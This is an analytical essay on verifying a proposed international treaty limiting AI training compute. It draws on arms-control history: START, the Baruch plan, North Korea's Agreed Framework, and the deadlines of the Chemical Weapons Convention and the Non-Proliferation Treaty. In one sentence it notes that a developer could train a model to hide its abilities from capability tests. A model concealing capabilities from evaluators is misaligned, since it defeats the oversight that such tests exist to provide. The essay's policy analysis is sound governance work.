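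This was a research proposal when Baker wrote, and the tools were still unfinished in late 2025. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, members would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips after the agreement begins, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until those mechanisms are ready. That access is workable but intrusive, and companies would have good reason to worry about what the inspectors might learn.

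### When the yardstick drifts

Because better training methods get the same ability from fewer operations, a fixed compute cap also loosens with time. If developers need *g* times less computation each year for the same result, then after *t* years a fixed cap allows training worth this much in the methods of the first year:

effective cap = original cap × *g*ᵗ

If training efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the cap allows the equivalent of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open model gpt-oss-120B used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the cap. With the cap unchanged, a company could legally train an equivalent model after about a year and a half at the slower rate, or after less than 11 months at the faster rate.

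Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, compared language models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a roughly 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. Over two years, a fixed cap would loosen about threefold at the low end of Ho's range and about 28-fold at the high end. Both estimates predate the recent spread of AI agents through the companies' research, which may have raised the rate.

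Planners could respond by lowering the cap on a schedule. If they expect a rate of three, they can cut the cap to a third of its level each year, from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ and then 1.1 × 10²³. But a mistake in the schedule compounds. If the true rate is six, the effective cap doubles every year despite the cuts, and after five years it is 32 times looser than planned. Planners could choose a steeper schedule to be safe, but that would forbid more harmless work.

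Lowering the cap can gain several years, but it also makes the cap harder to verify, because smaller clusters become able to break it. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. A cluster of 16 chips, which anyone could keep without monitoring, could then break it in about two weeks. The treaty's members would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters as well, so inspectors would need to visit far more owners, each with far fewer chips.

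The other reply is to slow the drift. The draft treaty's ban on some AI research is meant to do this, and it relies on whistleblowers as well as interviews. If the ban worked, *g* would stay close to one and a fixed cap would stay effective. The cap might also slow the drift a little, since researchers couldn't test their ideas on the largest models.

But research is much harder to monitor than chips. An idea for a better algorithm has no heat signature to detect, and a researcher can carry it out of a laboratory from memory. The Biological Weapons Convention, which also restricts laboratory research, is a discouraging precedent. It has no formal inspection process, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors exposed it. The defectors' role suggests that Scher and colleagues are right to put weight on people who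 might disclose secret work. Still, even if inspectors count chips accurately, a cap that depends on a research ban is only as reliable as the ban.

START's drafters faced a milder version of the same problem, since engineers could improve missiles without adding to their number. They limited how much the load of an existing type could grow, and treated a missile as a new type if, for example, its length or launch weight changed by 10 percent. These rules worked on objects that took years to redesign and that inspectors could measure, whereas an algorithm can change in an afternoon and there is no agreed way for inspectors to measure it.

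### Easy to check or close to the danger

The measure that inspectors can check most easily is rarely the one that matters most. START's warhead count for bombers, for example, could be far too low. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight but could carry up to 16. The United States could therefore have had 1,500 more warheads than the treaty's official ceiling of 6,000, and the Soviet Union 1,440 more, without breaking the treaty. There was some reason to discount bombers, because they take hours to reach their targets and are less useful for a surprise attack.

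The direction of a measure's error matters. Presuming that every launcher is loaded overstates the threat and leaves the owner less room under the ceiling. Undercounting bombers puts the risk on the other side. A compute cap can start out erring on the side of caution. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because, as they admit, nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. But as algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same compute, so a fixed cap steadily becomes less cautious.

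Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly, but the results depend on the testers' skill, and a developer who wanted to pass could train the model to hide what it knows. That makes tests a weak basis for routine checks on a rival. It makes more sense to use planned computation, which is easier to measure, to decide which training runs to examine, and a more demanding measure to decide what to do about them. The band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty could work this way. A developer's planned computation would bring a training run to the inspectors' attention, and they could then examine its methods and purpose before approving it. Models below 10²² FLOP would not be examined this way, which is another reason to keep that lower threshold under review.

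### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Researchers have often drawn on nuclear history for ideas about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and finds that the comparison can be useful even where it doesn't hold, because researchers can learn from why a nuclear method would fail for AI.

The comparison holds best for the basic procedure of declaring, watching and inspecting. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems of each kind, including those for START and New START. These systems caught the few serious violations that are known, though any that nobody discovered wouldn't be counted. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection. Governments then strengthened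 the system considerably.

This history supports starting with an imperfect system. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before either government let them inspect its long-range ones, and nuclear inspectors covered only research reactors before they covered whole countries. A register of large data centres would miss many chips at first, but governments could extend it later. But an inspectorate that visits only registered data centres could repeat the mistake made in Iraq.

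The physical comparison between chips and nuclear material is weaker. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Private companies own most of them, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. And there has been no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger.

The most serious difference is that a violation may be harder to undo. If inspectors find an illegal missile, its owner can destroy it and end the danger. If they find an illegally trained model, the developer may already have copied its weights to other countries, where they can run on far fewer chips than the training needed. Seizing the original data centre would not recover the copies. Hatz cites other researchers who find no direct nuclear parallel to this.

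AI inspectors would therefore have to work much faster than START inspectors. Under START, the two governments could wait six months between full data exchanges because one extra missile among more than a thousand changed little. But a single forbidden training run could matter by itself. At half speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cap, in just over three weeks, so a monthly inspection might come after the training had finished and the weights had been removed.

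## Ordering steps between rivals who do not trust each other

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival will keep its word. If both sides take a full step, such as closing half their weapons plants, the government gains 10. If it takes the step and the rival secretly doesn't, it loses 20. The expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

so the government should refuse, even though the rival is probably honest. Now suppose the two sides first try a step one-tenth the size, which gains 1 or loses 2, and the government takes the full step only if the rival complied. If a cheater would cheat at once, the plan is worth

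0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.8

The trial turns a bad bet into a good one because it exposes a cheater while little is at stake.

A patient cheater can spoil the plan by complying with the trial, as an honest rival would, and waiting to cheat on the full step, where it gains more. The government learns nothing from the trial, so it still puts the chance of honesty at 60 percent, and the full step is still worth −2.

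With these payoffs, the full step is worth taking once the chance that the rival is honest exceeds two-thirds. A successful trial raises the chance that far if more than a quarter of cheaters would have failed it. But cheaters will fail the trial only if they gain more by cheating on it than by waiting for the full step. Suppose a cheater gains 15 by betraying a full step and loses 5 by complying with one, and values a gain in the next round at 90 percent of the same gain now. Cheating on the one-tenth trial brings 1.5, while complying and waiting brings about 13, so the cheater will comply with the trial and betray the full step.

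The planners could make the trial bigger. With these numbers, a cheater would cheat at once only if the trial were at least two-thirds the size of the full step. At that size, the plan would still be worth about 4.7, but the government would risk losing 13.5 in the first round. Or the planners could add more steps, each no more than about one and a half times the size of the last, so that a cheater never gains by waiting. Going from one-tenth to the full size would then take six increases, or six years if each step lasts a year.

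The least burdensome solution is a small trial that is risky only for a cheater. Letting a rival's inspectors visit any site they choose might be a small burden for an honest government, but it could expose a secret programme. The US–China incident channel is not such a trial, because a government that planned to break a later limit on AI could still answer every call.

### Frightened rivals and dishonest ones

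A rival may also hold back because it is afraid. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for this case called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond, without demanding a particular response. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains that the initiating government makes these first moves unilaterally. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. Osgood wanted each move to be small enough that the country could still defend itself, and the government to keep going for a while even if the first few moves got no answer.

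Osgood thought the arms race itself gave grounds for hope. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) covered his talk to a Harvard disarmament group. He argued that each Cold War move already drew a matching reaction from the other side, so governments might match concessions as well as threats.

President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. This fits Osgood's theory, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments months earlier, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance.

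GRIT helps most when both sides would prefer to stop but neither believes the other shares that preference. It is less useful against a rival that wants to win, because small, safe concessions give a cheater little reason to reveal itself.

### Why steps grow at first

In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson models two partners who are each unsure of the other's motives. They choose the stakes together, and either can cooperate or betray the other at any time. They start with small stakes and raise them as each learns whether the other is a cheater. The stakes rise faster when both are unsure than when only one is.

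In the summary of an earlier research grant, Watson used arms-reduction treaties as an example. Governments rarely make a huge agreement quickly, because if one side cheated, the result would be disastrous for the side that followed through. Starting small can lead a party with no interest in long-term cooperation to cheat early. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that two well-meaning partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start. This is encouraging, but presumably they must be able to begin with very low stakes and have time to raise them.

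Experiments suggest that the first step shouldn't be too small. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, had pairs of strangers play a prisoners' dilemma twice. In this game, each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. The experimenters kept the total stakes fixed and varied how they were split between the rounds. Pairs earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. When the first round was worth much less than that, players gave up little by cooperating in it, so those who meant to cheat later cooperated too, and their partners learned less from seeing them cooperate.

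Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, repeated the experiment but let the players propose the split. With practice, they moved towards putting about a third of the stakes in the first round. They also earned more than players who had the same split imposed on them. One possible reason is that a player who proposes a sensible split shows some understanding of how to cooperate, though the computer didn't show whose proposal it had used.

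If the same ratio held for governments, a trial would need to be at least half the size of the main step, far more than the one-tenth in the opening example. But the players were risking small sums at a university, and some were willing to cooperate even when cheating paid better. Governments may be less willing to do so when their security is at stake.

### Why steps shrink near the end

Some steps are hard to take back. A government that has cut up its missiles can't quickly rebuild them, even if it learns that its rival has cheated. Lockwood and Thomas (2002) give disarmament as an example in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, which studies a game where neither side can ever reduce its level of cooperation. A betrayed government can therefore punish a cheater only by withholding further steps it would have taken. This rules out going straight to full cooperation, because nothing would be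 left to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas think the economist Thomas Schelling may have been the first to make the basic point, in 1960.

In one of their examples, each side benefits from the other's cooperation and pays a rising cost for its own:

payoff = other side's cooperation − ½ × (own cooperation)²

Both rivals would do best if each cooperated at a level of 1. Suppose each values next year's payoff at 80 percent of this year's. The best path they can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. Close to full cooperation, a little more from both sides adds almost nothing to their joint gain, but either side could still avoid the full burden of its own next step by not taking it. More patience moves the limit closer to 1 but never all the way.

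Each side would lose little by stopping short here, getting 0.48 a year at a level of 0.8 compared with 0.50 at full cooperation. The result also depends on the last steps being worth less than the earlier ones. Lockwood and Thomas show that when each further step is as valuable as the last, impatient governments can't cooperate at all, while patient ones can get as close to full cooperation as they like, though their steps still shrink along the way.

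In Watson's model, the steps grow because each partner needs to find out what the other wants. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, both partners already know this, and the steps shrink because each must keep enough in reserve to punish a betrayal. Governments that face both problems might reasonably take their largest steps in the middle of the process.

Limits on AI are often easier to reverse than disarmament. If a government finds that a rival has secretly resumed training, it can end its own pause the next day. In theory, two patient governments that could reliably monitor each other might move straight to a complete pause, without gradual steps. But a cheater would keep any model it had trained before being caught, and if a few weeks' lead could decide the outcome, resuming training would do little to help the other government.

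### When an honest party refuses inspection

A small trial works best if it puts a heavy burden on a cheater and a light one on everyone else. Inspection may burden honest governments heavily too. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments seldom agree to limit arms, even though limits would avoid the cost of an arms race. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a government could in principle let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying. They argue that governments refuse because inspectors also see things that would help an enemy.

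Inspectors must therefore see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If catching a cheater requires more access than a government can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

A refusal to admit inspectors can be misleading, as it was in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to look there, because that agency had also hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam had reason to fear inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had reportedly used them to contact people plotting against him. Senior American officials took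 the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Iraq was hardly an honest partner, since it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, but anyone who judged by access to the palaces would have wrongly concluded that it still had such weapons.

The trade-off also affects which weapons governments limit. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections, because spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers and only inspectors could track this. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

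AI chips are more like those aircraft factories than like battleships, because the same chips have both harmless and forbidden uses. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which would have been easier to check but would have badly hurt the civilian economy. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a milder version of this idea. Its limit on unmonitored chips burdens harmless users to make dangerous ones easier to find.

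Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where sites belong to civilian companies and hold few other secrets. Most AI data centres are privately owned, which helps, but they may also hold the model weights and algorithms that a rival most wants to steal. The trade-off will therefore probably stay severe until inspectors can check how a chip has been used without learning much else.

The superpowers found a similar compromise for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. It later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others. Another solution is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a party has complied. Each side would have to believe the other hadn't infiltrated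 it. The American use of inspections in Iraq makes that harder to believe.

Coe and Vaynman rely mainly on evidence of what officials thought at the time, and they concentrate on a few cases. Those cases include some of the largest arms races in history, and the theory explains why some weapons were limited and others weren't. It is less clear how many other failures to agree had the same cause.

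### Control first or disarmament first

The United States and the Soviet Union confronted this problem at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. No government could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

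Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force. They would work out the details of control afterwards.

Each plan required the other side to take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, and the inspectors' maps could have doubled as a list of targets. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its stock, then about nine bombs, while the Soviet Union was secretly building its own and before anyone could check.

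In December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. In 1948 the Soviet government offered a compromise in which the ban and the controls would take effect at the same time. This settled the order in principle, but not how much the inspectors could see or whether an international authority would own the plants. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly that both plans had assumed.

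The two governments came closer to agreement in 1961. John McCloy, for the United States, and Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, issued a joint statement of eight principles for general disarmament on 20 September, and the General Assembly welcomed it in December. Control would accompany disarmament from beginning to end, so neither had to come first. Disarmament would proceed in stages, each in effect a milestone with a time limit, and at no stage could any country gain a military advantage. The next stage could start only after the parties confirmed that everyone had completed the last one and that any extra inspections it required were ready.

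McCloy also wanted inspectors to verify the weapons that each country kept. Zorin refused, arguing that this would be control over armaments rather than disarmament and would legalise spying. McCloy left the sentence proposing this out of the joint statement, and they recorded their disagreement in letters. Both had a serious point, because inspectors who only watch a country destroy 100 missiles can't tell whether it has 50 or 500 left, but they would learn where the remaining missiles are by counting them.

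The American draft of April 1962 suggested a way around this. Each country would divide its territory into zones and gradually open more of them to inspection, so that it would reveal more as both sides disarmed. The governments still disagreed about what to cut first. The Soviet Union wanted the first stage to eliminate all missiles and aircraft that could deliver nuclear weapons, which would have removed the main American advantage. The United States preferred to cut major weapons by 30 percent, which would have preserved its lead. Both could claim to follow the principle that no stage should favour either side, and neither draft became a treaty.

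### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

By 1994, the United States feared that North Korea was about to extract plutonium for bombs from the used fuel of its reactor at Yongbyon. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October. North Korea would freeze its reactors and the plant that separated plutonium. In return, an American-led group of countries would supply fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bombs.

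| Step | Who owed it | When due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reactors and the separation plant | North Korea | Within a month | Inspectors confirmed the freeze in November 1994 |
| Begin fuel oil deliveries | United States | Within three months | Oil arrived in January 1995, but later shipments often ran late |
| Reduce barriers to trade | Both | Within three months | Washington eased a few sanctions in January 1995, but most of the relief came in 2000 |
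| Sign a contract for the new reactors | Both | April 1995, if possible | Signed in December 1995 |
| Finish the new reactors | American-led group | Target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
| Account fully for past plutonium | North Korea | Before key nuclear parts arrived | Never reached |
| Dismantle the old reactors | North Korea | By the time the new ones were finished | Never reached |

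The United States fell behind on its steps first. Republicans opposed to the deal won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and the government struggled to pay for the oil. But North Korea also caused some of the delay. It objected to accepting a South Korean reactor design, which held up the contract, and in 1996 one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea during a spying mission, which delayed the project again.

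North Korea committed the most serious breach. American intelligence concluded that by the late 1990s the country had begun seeking equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The freeze covered the reactors and plutonium plants, but the Agreed Framework also committed North Korea to take steps towards carrying out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. American officials confronted North Korea with their evidence in October 2002. They said the North Koreans admitted to the programme, but North Korea denied making the admission.

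The agreement then collapsed within three months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

The freeze worked as an interim limit. It kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years and stopped work on two much larger reactors, which North Korea never finished and which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Washington learned much less from the freeze as a trial step, because North Korea could keep to it at Yongbyon while working on uranium elsewhere, much as the cheater in the opening example complies while waiting for a larger prize.

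The timing also encouraged both sides to hedge. North Korea shut down Yongbyon within weeks, but the reactors it was promised were not due for nine years. North Korea could restart Yongbyon if Washington didn't deliver, and Washington could withhold the reactors if North Korea cheated. These options protected both governments, but neither had gained enough to hurry. Smaller rewards in between, such as parts of an electricity grid, could have tested both sides more often.

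### Why the last steps are hardest

The Agreed Framework also put off its hardest inspection. Inspectors had found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. American intelligence thought the country might already have enough for one or two bombs, which mattered a great deal because it was supposed to end up with none.

A small hidden stock becomes more important as declared stocks shrink. If one of two countries hides ten warheads, its advantage is less than one percent when each has declared 1,550 and 10 percent when each has declared 100. If they have agreed on zero, the cheater is the only one of the two with nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement limiting a skilled state to 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none.

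Leaving out their adjustment for time, their condition for deterring a cheater is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to get the weapon succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most a cheater could lose if the deal collapsed, *G* is what it would gain from a successful attempt, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If *G* is 30, monitoring has to catch at least 38 percent of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If *G* rises to 50 because nobody else has the weapon, that minimum rises to 88 percent.

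Past production makes such accuracy hard to achieve. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the measured stock of American plutonium was 2.8 tonnes below the amount in its records, out of about 111 tonnes that the country had made or acquired. Most of the gap probably came from measurement errors and poorly recorded waste, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs at eight kilograms each, the figure international inspectors use. A rival's inspectors are unlikely to account for American plutonium more closely than the United States can.

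The Soviet Union came to accept some of this during the talks of the 1960s. Its first draft would have eliminated all nuclear missiles in the first stage. In September 1962 Gromyko offered to let both superpowers keep a small number until the end of the second stage, and a year later he extended this to the end of the third. These missiles would have protected each side if the other had hidden some, but keeping them also postponed the problem of hidden missiles to the end of the plan.

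South Africa shows that a country can give up all its nuclear weapons. It secretly built six bombs, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and revealed them in 1993. Inspectors went through its production records and found no sign that it had kept any. But South Africa wasn't disarming in exchange for a nuclear rival doing the same, so its security didn't depend on whether a rival gave up its last weapons.

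### Would the last step be as hard for AI?

Consider a government that hides 10,000 H100s. At half speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The advantage this gives depends on how tightly everyone else is limited:

| Compute cap for everyone else | Hidden run compared with the largest legal run |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About one-sixth the size |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 times |
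| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 times |

As with warheads, a hidden stock of a given size matters more as the limit falls. The cheater would be behind companies that obey the law at the first cap in the table, but far ahead of them at the last, which Scher and colleagues propose.

However, one hidden chip can't train a dangerous model, whereas one hidden warhead can destroy a city. An agreement on AI could therefore leave small numbers of chips alone rather than aim for zero. A cluster of 16 H100s would take years to exceed even the lowest cap in the table, so inspectors could miss many such clusters without much harm. That margin will shrink as training methods improve, so the last step could get harder after the parties think they have completed it.

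Finished models resemble warheads more closely. If governments agreed to delete a dangerous model, one of them could keep a copy of the weights on a few hard drives, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. Inspectors might have more success looking for the chips running the model, though there could be few of them.

Whether a hidden run would be decisive also depends on how quickly others could respond. Rebuilding destroyed chip stocks could take years, but others could resume training within days of discovering the breach if their chips were still in monitored data centres. Keeping the chips makes the last step less frightening for honest governments, but it also makes it easier for any government to break out of the agreement. If AI systems could already improve their successors without human help, even a few weeks' delay in discovering a breach might be too long.

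This suggests lowering a compute cap only as fast as inspectors get better at finding hidden chips. A single site would need about 6,300 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at half speed, but only about 63 to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000. Governments could therefore come close to enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ against hidden sites from the outside, though they would still need inspectors inside the large data centres they know about. To enforce a cap of 10²⁴, they would have to find clusters more than a hundred times smaller than those satellites can spot, and a cheater could also try to link several small sites together. If governments adopted the lower cap too early, the honest ones would fall behind any that had hidden chips, possibly without knowing it.

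## Milestones set by date, and what follows when one is missed

Most governments set milestone dates in advance rather than wait to see how inspection is going, because legislatures need to budget for the work and each party wants to know when the others will finish. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but negotiators have to choose it by forecast and may know little about how hard the work will be. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal handled dates in very different ways.

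### Chemical weapons: 1, 20, 45 and 100 percent

The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has republished, puts the most dangerous weapons in Category 1. These include mustard gas and nerve agents such as sarin. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. Each original party had to destroy 1 percent of its Category 1 stock within three years of that date, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of it within ten.

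Destroying the first percent mostly tested the machinery, since each party also had to finish testing its first destruction plant within two years. A party on schedule would then destroy 9.5 percent of its stock a year in the second phase, 12.5 percent in the third and more than 18 percent in the last.

Because the targets were percentages, the negotiators did not have to argue over quotas. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. If both had destroyed 45 percent of their stockpiles on time, the gap between them would have fallen from 12,000 tonnes to 6,600.

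| Share to destroy | Original deadline | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 April 2000 | Missed, reached in April 2003 | Met |
| 20% | 29 April 2002 | Missed, asked to move it to 2007 | Met |
| 45% | 29 April 2004 | Missed, at about 49% by the end of 2010 | Missed, at about 39% in April 2006 |
| 100% | 29 April 2007, later 29 April 2012 | Finished 27 September 2017 | Finished 7 July 2023 |

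The completion dates come from statements by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty (OPCW, 2017; OPCW, 2023).

Russia fell behind at once. The Arms Control Association's *Russia's New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction* attributed this to the Russian government's lack of a clear political and financial commitment. In May 2000 the treaty's members gave Russia more time to destroy the first percent by merging that deadline with the next one, according to Brugger (2000) in *CWC Conference Meets, Extends Deadline for Russia*. Russia missed the merged deadline too. Boyd (2002) reported in *Deadlines Extended for Russian Chemical Demilitarization* that in October 2002 the members extended both targets "in principle" without setting new dates. Russia reached 1 percent in April 2003 by destroying 400 tonnes of mustard gas at a plant in Gorny.

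The drafters had tried to stop this kind of slippage. Under the annex, a party that expected to miss an interim deadline had to request an extension at least 180 days ahead and explain how it would meet the next deadline. An extension did not move the later deadlines, so a party that fell behind would have to catch up. But Russia was too far behind to catch up realistically, and it asked the members to move the whole series of deadlines.

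The United States did well at first and then slowed down. In April 2006 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that the country would have destroyed only 66 percent of its stock by April 2012. Nguyen's *U.S. Unable to Meet CWC 2012 Deadline* reported that a defence official expected the work to last until 2017. The US government still asked for an extension to April 2012, because the treaty allowed no later date. The members granted it that December in OPCW's *Request by the United States of America* (2006), on condition that the United States report its progress every 90 days. For more than five years, then, the US government had an official deadline it had already said it would miss.

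By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 percent of its Category 1 chemical weapons, far more than Rumsfeld had forecast, but destroying the rest took another eleven and a half years, longer than forecast. The remaining weapons were mostly in Colorado and Kentucky, where residents had objected to incineration, so the army had to build plants that used other methods.

### The decision of December 2011

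By 2011 it was clear that Russia, the United States and Libya would miss the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline for destroying their weapons, and the treaty allowed no more extensions. The members could have suspended the three countries' rights or reported them to the United Nations. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), the OPCW's Executive Council didn't consider the treaty's formal penalties viable.

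The members chose closer supervision. Under OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), each late country had to finish "in the shortest time possible" and name its own completion date. It had to report to every regular session of the Executive Council, while the organisation's director-general reported separately, based on what inspectors had seen. The members would review progress every year, and delegations would visit the destruction plants. The decision also noted that the delays were unrelated to the three countries' commitment to the treaty.

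Iran voted against it. Its delegation wanted the members to recognise that the late countries were in breach, tell the United Nations and set a strict new time limit. In *Train Wreck*, the American law professor David Koplow (2012) was almost as critical. He called the delays a "material breach", though he saw no bad faith in them and thought the remaining weapons had little military value. He wanted the United States to admit the violation publicly, because a powerful country that negotiates its way out of one treaty weakens all of them.

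Koplow has a good point about precedent, and the members would probably have been less understanding with a small country they distrusted. But supervision was enough in this case. The United States finished almost three months before the deadline it had set itself, 30 September 2023. No one can know whether penalties would have made either country work faster, but by then the main obstacles seem to have been money and engineering, which penalties would not have provided.

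### Why the destruction continued

Both countries had reasons to finish that didn't depend on the deadline. In 1986, eleven years before the treaty took effect, the US Congress ordered the army to destroy chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization*. Russia had help from the United States, which paid about $1 billion for most of a plant at Shchuch'ye, and from Canada and Britain, according to NTI. When American aid ended in 2013, Russia still had thousands of tonnes to destroy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wondered whether it would carry on alone, but it did, and finished four years later.

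The treaty also restricted what a country could do with its remaining chemical weapons during the delay. Under the annex, it could move them out of storage only to destroy them. It could maintain them while inspectors monitored the work, but it could not replace the chemicals or modify the munitions. A country that finished late therefore gained little from the delay, and in 2012 it held only what remained of the stock it had declared.

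All of this applies only to declared weapons. Inspectors have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of them. PBS's *U.S. set to destroy its last chemical weapons* noted continuing concern that Russia and Syria had kept undeclared stocks. The percentages measured progress against each party's own baseline declaration, so a government that left weapons out could reach 100 percent and still have chemical weapons.

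### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's steps and actions

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty sets no timetable for disarmament, so its members have tried to add one at the review conferences they hold about every five years.

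In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament. Most were commitments to ratify, preserve, reduce or report something, with no set amount or deadline. The clearest deadline was for a treaty banning the production of nuclear material for bombs, which the members wanted negotiators to finish within five years.

Few of the steps were fully met. The nuclear powers came closest on testing, since none of the five announced a nuclear test explosion in the next 25 years. American and Russian arsenals shrank. But the treaty to ban all nuclear tests never entered into force, and neither did START II, a planned successor to START that the steps had called for. They had also called for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. In 2000, governments had hoped to complete negotiations on material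 for bombs within five years, but the negotiations hadn't started by 2010.

The 2010 conference produced a longer list of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. It again asked for the talks on bomb material, this time with no deadline for finishing them. One action that governments clearly carried out was bringing New START into force. But Russia and the United States had signed that treaty before the conference opened, so little of the credit belongs to the list. The conference also asked the nuclear powers to report on their disarmament efforts in 2014. They did so under shared headings, but without a common standard for how much detail to give.

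Alongside the actions, the members endorsed holding a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It didn't take place that year. No penalty followed, but at the 2015 review conference the United States blocked the final document over a new proposal for such a meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia blocked the next conference's final document because it mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces had occupied.

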